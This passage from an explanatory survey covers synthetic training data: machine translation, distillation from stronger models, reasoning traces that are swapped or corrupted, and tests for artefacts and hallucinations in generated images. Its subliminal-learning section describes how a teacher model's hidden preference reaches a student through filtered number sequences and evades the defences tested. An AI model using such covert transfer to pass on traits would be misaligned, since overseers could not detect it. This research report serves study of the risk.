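In *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) had language models extract rules, example sentences and vocabulary from grammar books, then use these to generate training pairs. They measured the results with ChrF++, which compares short sequences of characters and words with a reference translation. The synthetic pairs improved on the small real dataset in 75% of the set-ups for Kalamang, a Papuan language, and 59% for Tuatschin, a Romance one, so the choice of set-up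 matters. The largest gains were 8.8 points for Kalamang, 5.3 for Tuatschin and 3.3 for Mandan, a Siouan language.

*TopXGen* (2025) also reports that synthetic pairs help smaller models translate into languages with little data, but notes that the generator must already be proficient in the language. Generators are least likely to be proficient in the languages that most need synthetic data.

Literal translation persists in these models too. For *Lost in Literalism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked expert translators to mark unnatural passages in translations by language models. On average, 45.0% of English–Chinese documents and 51.1% of German–English ones were unnatural in more than a fifth of their text. The paper traces this partly to fine-tuning on reference translations from older benchmarks. In a sample of these references, 40.4% of the English–Chinese examples and 34.2% of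 the German–English ones exceeded the same threshold.

When asked to polish its own translations, GPT-4 cut the share of unnatural documents from 43% to 25%. Li and colleagues therefore used language models to polish the reference translations before training on them, and they report more natural output in both automatic and human evaluations. The target text in this method is synthetic, whereas back-translation pairs a synthetic source with real target text.

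Translated test sets remain a problem for general language models. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Park and colleagues in which models trained on translated data adapted to its artefacts and got inflated scores on benchmarks with the same artefacts. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) cites two studies in which tuning on translated instructions weakened a model's preference for idiomatic language. Translated benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting that loss.

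Developers still use such benchmarks. *BYOL* (2026) evaluates models for Chichewa and Māori partly on a machine-translated version of XNLI. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) reports that small models trained on machine-translated text get encouraging scores on standard benchmarks, but calls for larger studies with more emphasis on language quality. Artetxe and colleagues had recommended writing test examples separately in each language or, where the originals are in English, translating whole documents to keep the wording consistent across related sentences.

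## Language models trained on other models' answers and reasoning

Developers also use distillation, in which they train a language model (the student) on answers written by a stronger model (the teacher). In early 2023, distillation looked like a cheap way to copy ChatGPT, and Vicuna's developers claimed that their student model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

### Students that sounded like ChatGPT

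Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They gathered about 50,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a published dataset, and 10,000 exchanges from Discord channels. They used up to 150 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this text to fine-tune three open models: GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion.

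About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated about 70% of the students' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the students did no better than the untuned models on exam questions (MMLU), short programming tasks (HumanEval) or factual questions (Natural Questions), and more training data did not help.

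The researchers also trained students on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions. The table gives scores on that benchmark, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Student | Untuned | Trained on the broad mixture | Trained on the 6,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Training on narrow data closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between LLaMA 13B and ChatGPT, while training on the broad mixture widened it. Answer format may explain some of this difference. Natural Questions accepts only an exact match with the reference answer, so it would mark a correct answer wrong if the student model put it in a conversational sentence. The 6,000 questions trained the student models on short answers.

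What the students did learn was ChatGPT's style:

| | Untuned LLaMA | Student, 20 million tokens | Student, 150 million tokens | ChatGPT, answering again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT did | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

A student model and ChatGPT were asked how one machine-learning method improves on another. Both answered with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the student model's answer was completely wrong, while ChatGPT's was mostly correct.

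A confident, well-organised answer is more likely to be right if it comes from ChatGPT than from one of these student models. The raters seem to have treated style as a sign of quality, so a spurious feature distorted their ratings. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends. Gudibande and colleagues inferred the raters' reliance on style from the gap between ratings and benchmark results. They did not test it more directly by having raters compare answers that differed only in style.

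Gudibande and colleagues argue that a language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning on a thousand times less data can do little more than bring that knowledge out. They also warn that training a student model on answers that its pretraining didn't cover may teach it to guess. Ratings and benchmark scores both improved with a larger base model. One benefit of copying the teacher's style was that the students' output became less toxic.

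### Distillation that transfers ability

Later student models have learned more than style. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions to maths and coding problems. DeepSeek-R1, the teacher, is a reasoning model, which writes a long trace of attempts, checks and corrections before its answer.

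| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 47.6% | 60.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 48.9% | 57.0% |

These benchmarks check the final answer or run the code, so an authoritative tone does not raise the score. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, but the student model solved 12 more of them and improved on all five benchmarks in the study.

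The result can be reconciled with Gudibande and colleagues' because the training data covered a narrow range of tasks, as the 6,000 factual questions did, and the student already had much of the necessary ability. Li and colleagues let untuned models attempt each OlympiadBench problem many times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. After distillation, a student did about as well in one attempt as it had in 2 to 16 attempts before. Llama 3.1 8B, which had solved fewer than 10% of the problems in eight attempts, gained very little. Distillation may therefore mostly make a student more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally.

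The student also lost some ability outside the training tasks. Its score on school maths in several languages fell from 42.3% to 33.7%.

### Mazes paired with the wrong search

A student model trained on worked solutions might learn the reasoning in them, or it might only need some text between the question and the answer. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* by pairing problems with reasoning from other problems.

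The task was to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid of free cells and walls. A standard search algorithm, A\*, supplied the reasoning. It explores the grid from the start and always continues from the cell $n$ with the lowest

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps taken to reach the cell and $h(n)$ is the number of steps to the goal if there were no walls. The trace records two kinds of operation. "Create" adds a cell to the list of cells to explore, the open list, and "close" marks a cell as explored.

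Suppose the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5). The algorithm closes the start and creates its free neighbours. For the cell (1, 4), which is one step from the start and two from the goal, it writes `create 1 4 c1 c2`.

This format lets a program check every step. The researchers' validator replays the operations and rejects a trace that enters a wall, creates a cell that is not next to the last closed one, or closes a cell that is not on the open list. It also rejects a trace that never reaches the goal or leads to a different path from the model's answer. A separate check determines whether the path itself is legal and reaches the goal.

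The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a trace and a correct path. In the swapped training set, every maze kept its own path but received another maze's trace, so the traces kept their structure but did not match their mazes. The table gives the share of test mazes solved. "Wilson" mazes have no loops, "random walls" are grids with walls scattered over 30–50% of the cells, and "caves" are open chambers that appeared in no training set.

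| Training data | Wilson | Random walls | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, paths only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Wilson, matching traces | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% | 0.2% | 11.7% |
| Random walls, matching traces | 40.8% | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8% | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never produced a valid trace, but they solved at least as many mazes as the models trained on matching traces, both on the kind of maze they had trained on and on most other kinds. A second training run on mazes with random walls, from different starting weights, gave a similar result (86.8% solved with swapped traces, 64.9% with matching ones).

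Matching traces may have a disadvantage, because a model that has learned to take its path from the trace will get the path wrong when the trace is wrong. A model trained on swapped traces has learned not to rely on the trace. The matching models also wrote malformed traces more often. Among the models trained on random walls, 31% of the matching model's traces could not be parsed, compared with 4% of the swapped model's. The results do not show how much of the difference in accuracy is due to malformed traces.

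In a smaller experiment, swapping a moderate share of the traces lowered accuracy, and swapping all of them restored it. The researchers conclude that traces need to be consistent rather than correct. If only half the traces match, a model can neither rely on them nor safely ignore them.

Further training that rewarded only correct paths made the traces less trustworthy. Accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1% for the model trained on random walls with matching traces, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

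The benefit of swapped traces disappeared in a model already trained on ordinary text. Qwen3-8B solved 99.7% of Wilson mazes after fine-tuning on paths only and 98.0% after fine-tuning on swapped traces. On caves, it solved 61.5% with paths only and 38.1% with swapped traces. On another kind of maze, it solved 99.3% with matching traces, 78.2% with paths only and 76.6% with swapped traces. Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with their main finding, although swapped traces did not help this model and matching traces sometimes did.

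### Damaged solutions to maths problems

Li and colleagues also took 4,618 correct solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, damaged the traces in several ways and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. The table gives average accuracy on four maths benchmarks.

| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 54.2% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Leading to wrong answers | 63.1% |
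| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps in random order | 56.1% |
| All steps taken from other problems | 44.5% |

(The paper prints 56.7% for the untuned model, but the four scores it lists average 54.2%.)

They conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its steps matters little. Many wrong digits in the traces did little harm to the student's performance, but shuffling the steps removed most of the gain. Students trained on shuffled steps began over 92% of their answers with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider.

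Structure and content are harder to separate than the conclusion suggests. Replacing every digit destroyed performance, so content matters once enough of it is changed. A solution with a wrong final answer may still contain mostly sound reasoning, and replacing all the steps with steps from other problems changes their content as well as their order.

That last version is the most similar to the swapped mazes, yet it left the student about 10 points below the untuned model. One reason may be that each swapped maze trace was a complete, coherent search, while Li and colleagues assembled theirs from steps in many different solutions. Another may be that Qwen2.5 could already solve many of the problems, so bad examples could damage that ability, whereas the maze models started with no ability to solve mazes.

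### A follow-up on school maths

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), two of whom had also worked on the maze study, repeated the swap in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* with maths problems whose solutions a program can check. They used iGSM, which generates school-style word problems and records which quantities depend on which. They trained small models from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on problems of up to 23. All the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 22, and always answering 0 would score about 15%.

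| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The paper stresses that swapped traces, which come from other problems, preserve high accuracy on familiar problems. But in this task, the model trained on them did worse than the model trained without traces, and on longer problems it was barely better than always answering 0. Its average accuracy of 81.7% comes mainly from short problems.

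Training on scrambled traces helped, even though no trace from the resulting models passed the checks. Scrambling shuffled all the tokens at the start of a trace, which made that part unreadable but kept its names and numbers. The model trained with 30% of sentences scrambled solved 74.9% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as the model trained without traces.

### Extra computation or stored results

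*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) sets out two competing explanations of why reasoning tokens improve answers. The first is that a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so more tokens before the answer mean more computation, whatever the tokens are. The second is that the tokens record facts and intermediate results that the model uses later. The paper favours the second explanation.

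Experiments with filler, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer, support the computation account. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that 50 dots raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on sums of two recalled facts from 21.1% to 24.1%, and that filler made of counting tokens raised a Kimi model's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler placed before the question brought no gain, as expected if the model uses the extra tokens to work on the question.

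*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) explains that filler dots let a transformer do more work in parallel but don't let it solve problems outside TC⁰, the class that roughly covers what can be computed in a fixed number of parallel steps. Written reasoning can take a transformer beyond that class, because each step can use the result of the last.

Other experiments suggest that the results in a reasoning trace matter more than its wording. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) finds that removing everything except numbers and symbols from a trace has little effect. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports 83% accuracy from traces with all prose removed and their lines in arbitrary order. But it also finds that the explicit answer is one of the essential parts of a trace, so the model may partly be reading the answer from the trace.

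The results with scrambled maths traces fit the storage account, since those traces kept the numbers. The results with swapped maths traces count against the idea that extra tokens are enough, because the swapped traces were as long as real ones but training on them worked worse than training on none. The maze results are harder to explain. Swapped traces raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 10.0% to 83.3%. Extra computation could be the reason, or writing out searches of other mazes may teach a model how cells connect and keep it from overfitting to the paths. Valmeekam and colleagues did not train a model with filler in place of the traces, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

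### A habit that looked like planning

People can also mistake a habit learned from training traces for reasoning. Every training trace in iGSM computed only the quantities its question required. Models trained on these traces did the same, which the iGSM researchers took as evidence of planning. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its own traces for 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% after ordinary training.

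They also found a simpler rule that the original model could have followed. Every training question asked for the quantity at the end of the chain, which nothing else depended on, so a model that always worked towards the end of the chain would appear to choose only the necessary steps.

To test this, Puduppully and colleagues left the text of each problem unchanged but asked about a different quantity. Among correctly answered 20-operation problems, the share of solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and in larger problems with more irrelevant information it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities in these solutions were on the path to the original end of the chain, compared with only 18–28% of the unnecessary quantities available in the problems.

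The model had therefore learned a spurious feature, the end of the chain, which the researchers could identify by breaking its link with the question. But the effect was small, since the model still reached more than 90% of its correct answers without unnecessary steps. Puduppully and colleagues overstate the result when they write that economy "fails" in this test.

Their other main finding is that when a model trained only on correct, economical traces answered correctly, its trace was invalid 0.5% of the time on 15-operation problems and 31.6% of the time on 23-operation problems. Just over half of the invalid traces on the 23-operation problems had no grammar or arithmetic errors and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities or named one that was not in the problem. A reader would have to check such a trace against the problem to find the error.

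*Position* (2025), by the group behind the maze study, argues that researchers should stop calling these tokens "thoughts". *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes treating them as the stored state of a computation, which need not match the meaning of the English words. The maze and maths experiments do not show that traces are always meaningless. On longer maths problems, models trained on correct traces did far better than those trained on swapped traces or none. Valmeekam and colleagues say only that a trace need not have a readable meaning.

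### Subliminal learning

In the maze and maths experiments, anyone who compared a trace with its problem could see the mismatch. In subliminal learning, however, a student model picks up a trait from data that has no visible sign of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes the experiment and extends it.

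In this procedure, developers first train a teacher model to prefer a certain animal. The teacher writes sequences of numbers, and a filter removes any explicit reference to the animal. A student model trained on the numbers then shows the same preference. Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer when the teacher and student started from different random weights.

Their explanation depends on the shared starting point. In a simplified version, teacher and student both begin with parameters $\theta_0$, and a small amount of training changes the teacher's by $\varepsilon\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the change in a model's output, on some unrelated input, for a small change in its parameters. The teacher's output on that input changes by about $\varepsilon J\Delta$. If the student takes one step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's,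 its parameters move by $\eta\varepsilon J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own is

$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta\,\varepsilon J^\top J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length is never negative, so the student's step can't take it away from the direction the teacher moved, whatever the input. If that direction included a preference for owls, copying the teacher's numbers tends to increase the student's preference for owls too.

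The calculation covers one small step by a student that copies the teacher's full output. A real student takes many steps and is trained only on the numbers the teacher produced. The calculation doesn't predict how strong the effect will be. It also doesn't hold when the two models start from different weights, because the difference in their outputs then reflects all their differences, and the overlap is no longer a square.

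### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues tested whether a student must share its teacher's starting point to pick up the teacher's preference. They used small models, mostly Pythia with 160 million parameters, and varied the starting weights, the order of the pretraining data and the architecture. They measured each student's probability of naming the target animal and compared it with that of control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

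| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo (different architectures) | 14% | 2.5 points |

In every row, far more students beat every control than expected by chance, so transfer does not require a shared start, although a shared start makes it much stronger. The medians cover only students that beat every control, so the typical effect between different models is even smaller than the medians shown. For Pythia, the strongest of these results tended to come after long training that made the student worse at ordinary language.

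The researchers found part of the signal in how often the teacher used each number. They drew numbers at random in the teacher's proportions, independently of the prompt and the preceding numbers. Training on these sequences preserved 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments on larger models, shuffling the teacher's numbers had removed most of the effect, so the signal may take different forms in different models. In Pythia, the signal resembles the generator traces in the security labels.

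Some developers now use a form of distillation in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every next token. Filtering the text leaves open an obvious route for transfer, because the teacher can give the animal's name a raised probability even if the name never appears. Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models trained this way. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the calculation sharply reduced transfer, though some remained when teacher and student were the same model.

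A teacher model passed on much less of its preference when statements of that preference came at the start of its training documents instead of the end, although it was about as biased in both cases. The strength of a teacher's preference therefore does not reliably predict how much of it a student model will pick up.

These traits are narrow preferences for particular animals, trees and colours. The effect also differs from the spurious features in the other cases because the student's preference doesn't help it predict a label and need not affect its target metric. A developer who measured only accuracy on maths or coding would have no reason to notice it.

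Ordinary text can also carry such preferences. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites experiments in which a bias survived faithful paraphrasing and was passed on even by text that contradicted it. It also cites an experiment in which a dataset meant to teach concise answers passed biases to models from other families, and none of the defences tested reliably detected those biases in the data.

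## Detecting spurious features and validating a gain

Many of the studies so far measured a change in a score without identifying the feature that caused it. A developer who wants to know more has to test separately whether the synthetic data contain an artefact, whether their content matches their labels, whether the trained model relies on the artefact, and whether a gain will last in use. One result doesn't settle the others. For example, a model may ignore the generator traces in its training data, and a dataset without traces may still be wrongly labelled.

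### Is there an artefact?

The standard test is to train a source classifier, a network that tries to tell real examples from synthetic ones. Let $A$ be the set of examples that it classifies as real. It is right on a share $P(A)$ of real examples and on a share $1 - G(A)$ of synthetic ones, so its balanced accuracy is

$$a = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(A) + 1 - G(A)\big], \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad 2a - 1 = P(A) - G(A) \le d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P, G).$$

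The inequality holds because the total variation distance is the largest such difference over all possible sets. A balanced accuracy of 90% therefore means the distance is at least 0.8. In *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024) derive the same bound from the classifier's error rate and use it to rank GANs by how closely their handwritten digits match real ones.

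The bound works in only one direction. A source classifier may score 50% because there is no difference to detect or because the classifier is weak. Tao and colleagues also show, for bell-shaped distributions, that the estimate gets less accurate as the two distributions get closer, which makes the test least reliable for the best generators.

The accuracy has to be measured on held-out examples, with an allowance for sampling error. If a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 held-out examples, half of them real, the 95% confidence interval has a lower end of about 88%, which lowers the bound to 0.76. Lu, Wang and colleagues apply a similar correction in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) when they check whether two road tests of a self-driving car covered comparable traffic. On artificial data with a small, localised difference, their classifier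 reached 53.1% accuracy, which was statistically significant but implies only that the distance is at least 0.06. Michel and Näf argue in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) that a significant result often means little on its own, because two distributions are seldom identical, and they recommend also reporting a lower bound on the distance.

A source classifier can also succeed for uninteresting reasons. If the synthetic set contains more examples of a rare class, recognising that class helps to identify the source, so the developer should compare real and synthetic examples within each class. Differences in file format or image size can reveal the source too.

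Lu and colleagues locate the difference by averaging the classifier's output over each example's nearest neighbours and flagging the neighbourhoods where the average is far from ½. The same step could show which kinds of synthetic training examples look least like real ones.

None of this shows that the downstream model uses the artefact. Qraitem and colleagues came a little closer by plotting the internal features of their animal classifiers. Real and synthetic images formed separate clusters in networks trained on mixed data, but lay closer together in the network trained in two stages. The mixed-data networks had evidently encoded whether an image was real or synthetic, but a network can encode a property without using it to choose an answer.

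### Does the content match the label?

A source classifier that takes only images as input cannot detect a wrong label on a flawless picture. To check the labels, the developer needs an independent judge of the content. If the label is an outline, a segmentation network trained on real images can produce a second outline, and the IoU measures how well the two agree. If the label is a class name, an expert can classify a random sample of the images without seeing the intended classes.

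The judge network also makes mistakes, so the developer should run it on real examples too. An IoU of 0.78 on synthetic images is reassuring if the network scores 0.80 on real ones, but not if it scores 0.95. A large drop may only mean that artefacts left by the generator are causing the network's errors, so someone should look at the worst cases.

Experts can disagree about what counts as an error. For Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGen*, two experts marked the hallucinated patches in 50 images. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

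$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often the experts agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If chance alone gave 70% agreement, for instance, actual agreement of 79% would give a kappa of 0.30. The two experts' kappa was 0.30, well below the 0.60 that Kim and colleagues treat as acceptable.

### HalluGen: planting known errors in brain scans

HalluGen avoids the need for such labels by creating the errors itself. Its main application is image restoration, in which a model turns a blurred scan from a cheap, low-field MRI machine into a sharp one. Kim and colleagues artificially degraded 1,450 sharp brain slices, so they knew the correct restoration for each one. They then used a diffusion model to restore each slice three times, once faithfully and twice with planted errors. This gave them 4,350 images and the location of every planted error.

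An intrinsic error contradicts the blurred scan. To plant one, HalluGen changes how the diffusion model removes noise. Let $y$ be the blurred scan, $\mathcal{A}$ the degradation, $\hat{x}_0$ the model's current estimate of the sharp image, and $m$ a mask that is 1 inside the chosen patches and 0 elsewhere. Leaving out the random noise, each step is

$$x_{t-1} = \text{denoise}(x_t) - \lambda \nabla \lVert (1-m) \odot (y - \mathcal{A}(\hat{x}_0)) \rVert^2 + \gamma \nabla \lVert m \odot (y - \mathcal{A}(\hat{x}_0)) \rVert^2.$$

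The term with the minus sign pulls the image towards agreement with the blurred scan outside the patches, while the term with the plus sign pushes it away from agreement inside them. The denoising keeps the result looking like a brain.

An extrinsic error fits the blurred scan but not the true sharp one. Blurring discards detail, so many sharp images match the same blurred scan. HalluGen keeps the whole image consistent with the blurred scan and pushes the chosen patches away from the true image, both in their pixels and in the features of a pretrained vision network.

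Comparing a restoration with its source, the blurred scan, cannot expose extrinsic errors. Inside the patches, the mean squared error between the two was 0.003 for images with extrinsic errors, 0.006 for faithful restorations and 0.039 for images with intrinsic errors.

### Why realism and FID don't settle the matter

Kim and colleagues measured the planted errors by dividing each image into grey matter, white matter and fluid, and comparing the result with the true scan inside the altered patches. They also measured FID over whole images.

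| Images | FID | IoU inside the patches |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful restorations | 0.32 | 0.861 |
| Patches rotated at random | 0.32 | 0.393 |
| HalluGen, using SAM features | 0.36 | 0.367 |
| HalluGen, using MedSAM features | 0.41 | 0.363 |
| HalluGen, using DINOv3 features | 0.43 | 0.362 |

FID hardly rose even though the anatomy inside the patches was badly wrong. It did not rise at all when the researchers only rotated patches, although this left visible artefacts. Each image had at most three altered patches, up to 24 pixels wide, together covering less than 3% of a slice. FID summarises whole images and then whole collections, so small local errors have little effect on it.

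Human inspection did no better. Two experts who saw HalluGen's images mixed with faithful restorations identified 50.5% correctly, about the same as guessing. The result shows that an image can have the wrong anatomy and still convince an expert, though two people are too few to show that no radiologist could spot the errors.

Measures that compare each image with its true version often fail to tell hallucinated images from faithful ones too. Kim and colleagues scored these measures by AUC, the chance that a measure rates a random hallucinated image as worse than a random faithful one, with 0.5 being no better than guessing. For a more realistic test, they also hand-labelled 300 outputs from three existing restoration models.

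| Measure | Planted intrinsic errors | Planted extrinsic errors | Existing models' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (pixel differences) | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| LPIPS (perceptual similarity) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| SHAFE with ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| SHAFE with MedSAM | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| SHAFE with DINOv3 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

SHAFE is their own measure. It computes the difference $\delta_i$ between the restored and true image for each patch, using a vision network's features, and gives the worst patches more weight:

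$$\text{SHAFE} = \sum_i w_i \delta_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\delta_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\delta_j/\tau}}.$$

Suppose 99 patches have a difference of 0.01 and one has a difference of 0.5. The ordinary average is 0.015, which is easy to overlook. With $\tau = 0.1$, the bad patch gets 58% of the weight and the score is 0.29.

The results on planted errors may overstate SHAFE's performance. Kim and colleagues used MedSAM and DINOv3 features to create extrinsic errors, and two versions of SHAFE use those same features to detect errors. The ResNet-50 version avoids this overlap, but it did no better than PSNR on the existing models' outputs. The DINOv3 version scored 0.79 on those outputs, which is the most encouraging result, but the score depends on hand labels of a kind that experts disagree about.

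The researchers also trained a network to detect hallucinations without the true image, using only the restoration and the blurred scan. Its AUC was 0.91 on planted intrinsic errors, 0.77 on planted extrinsic errors and 0.73 on the outputs of existing models. The detector was trained on synthetic data and did worst on these real outputs, which matter most. One likely reason is that errors are hard to plant in smooth regions with HalluGen, and its users can't control what an error depicts, so real failures may include kinds that were missing from the training data.

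### CHEM: measuring unusually large errors

Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025), in *CHEM*, score the restoration model instead of single images. They first apply a wavelet transform, which describes an image by coefficients, each representing detail of a certain size at a certain place. They also use shearlets, which better capture edges in different directions. Invented textures tend to show up in a few large coefficients, so they are easier to detect there than in the raw pixels.

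The next step uses conformal prediction, a way to set error margins without assuming that errors follow a particular distribution. On a set of images with known true versions, Li and colleagues find a margin $R_j$ for each coefficient such that the true value lies within $R_j$ of the model's value at least 99% of the time. If $\hat{c}_j$ is the model's coefficient and $c_j$ the true one, the hallucination score is

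$$H_j = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big\{\max(|\hat{c}_j - c_j| - R_j,\ 0),\ \theta\big\}\Big],$$

averaged over all coefficients. An error of 0.5 with a margin of 0.3 adds 0.2, and an error within the margin adds nothing. The cap $\theta$ stops one huge error from dominating.

In a test of three networks that sharpen galaxy images, using 2,232 images, Learnlets, which has about 22,000 parameters, had a similar mean squared error to a U-Net with 7.8 million but a much better score on CHEM, a measure of hallucination. Squared error and CHEM also ranked methods differently when ordinary photographs were enlarged four-fold. A diffusion method called DPS had the lowest average squared error but some of the worst CHEM scores, while a model called RAM had a higher squared error but was among the best by CHEM. That comparison used only 50 image patches.

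Li and colleagues also report a trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. After a certain point in training, the U-Net's training loss kept falling while its hallucination score on test images rose. Ordinary overfitting would produce the same pattern, so this is weak evidence that accuracy itself causes hallucination.

CHEM sets its margins from the model's own errors, so a model that often makes large errors in the same coefficient gets a wide margin there. The score therefore mostly measures how much worse the rare errors are than the usual ones. CHEM also treats an erased structure the same as an invented one. When Li and colleagues compared CHEM with an earlier method for locating hallucinations on one galaxy image, the top 1% of pixels flagged by each had an IoU of only 0.03 to 0.05. Chance would give 0.005, so the methods agreed somewhat, but there is still no accepted standard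 for deciding where a hallucination is.

CHEM and SHAFE both require the true version of each image, so they suit restoration and paired translation, where a developer can hold back some pairs for testing. They cannot assess an image generated from random numbers or a text prompt, because such an image has no true version.

### Does the model use the artefact?

Suppose a classifier separates class A from class B, and in its training data most As were real and most Bs were synthetic. To find out whether it relies on the source, the developer needs test images that break this link, namely synthetic As and real Bs. These invented results come from a test set with equal numbers of all four kinds:

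| Source of test images | Class A correct | Class B correct |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 95% | 38% |
| Synthetic | 40% | 96% |

The problem appears only when the developer splits the results by class and source together. Accuracy averages 95.5% when class and source are paired as they were in training and 39% when they are not, a gap of 56.5 points. The gap is not visible in the mean accuracy of 67%, which looks like that of a mediocre classifier, or in the results split by source alone (66.5% and 68%) or by class alone (67.5% and 67%).

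The gap also measures how much the source changes the classifier's answers. The classifier answers "A" for 95% of real As and 62% of real Bs, or 78.5% overall. For synthetic images, the figures are 40% and 4%, or 22% overall. The share of "A" answers is therefore 56.5 points higher for real images, even though half the images from each source are As. A classifier that ignored the source would have a gap near zero, and one that used only the source would have a gap of 100 points, as the heart-scan classifier nearly did. With 100 images for each combination of class and source, the gap's margin of error is about 7 points.

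With real images alone, the developer would see 95% for A and 38% for B and might conclude that B is harder to recognise. The synthetic images make that explanation less likely, because B is the easy class in those images.

If a model might combine the source with another feature, such as the background, the table should include that feature too. Qraitem and colleagues note that crossing background with source doubles the number of groups a training method has to correct for, which is hard when the rarest groups have few images. Having few images in those groups also makes the test less precise.

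### Changing only the artefact

The table still leaves room for doubt, because real and synthetic images may differ in content. A generator might draw As badly and exaggerate the signs of B, which would explain two of the four cells. A stronger test adds the artefact to real images while keeping their content fixed, for instance by passing them through the generator's compression and decoding. If $x_i$ is a real image, $x_i'$ the processed copy and $s_A$ the classifier's score for class A, the effect over $m$ images is

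$$\Delta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[s_A(x_i') - s_A(x_i)\big].$$

If the classifier has learned that traces indicate class B, $\Delta$ will be negative. Almost any distortion can change a score, so the developer should also measure the effect of an equally strong distortion that carries no trace, such as random noise, and compare the two. Removing the artefact from synthetic images would test the same thing in reverse but is harder to do cleanly, as the filters used on the security labels showed.

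This test applies to a trained model. To measure how much an artefact harms training, the developer has to change the training images and retrain the model, as researchers did with the aircraft photographs and the night-time traffic lights.

Heat maps can suggest which feature to test, but a few chosen maps cannot replace a controlled test. Qraitem and colleagues used RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the classifier's score changes. For one photograph of a dog, the networks trained on mixed data relied partly on a man's feet and on what seemed to be the bottom of a couch. A map shows which pixels are useful, but not which of their properties the network uses. A highlighted paw could mean the network responds to the number of toes or to the texture of generated fur. A faint trace spread over the whole picture may not produce a bright spot.

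### Is the gain real?

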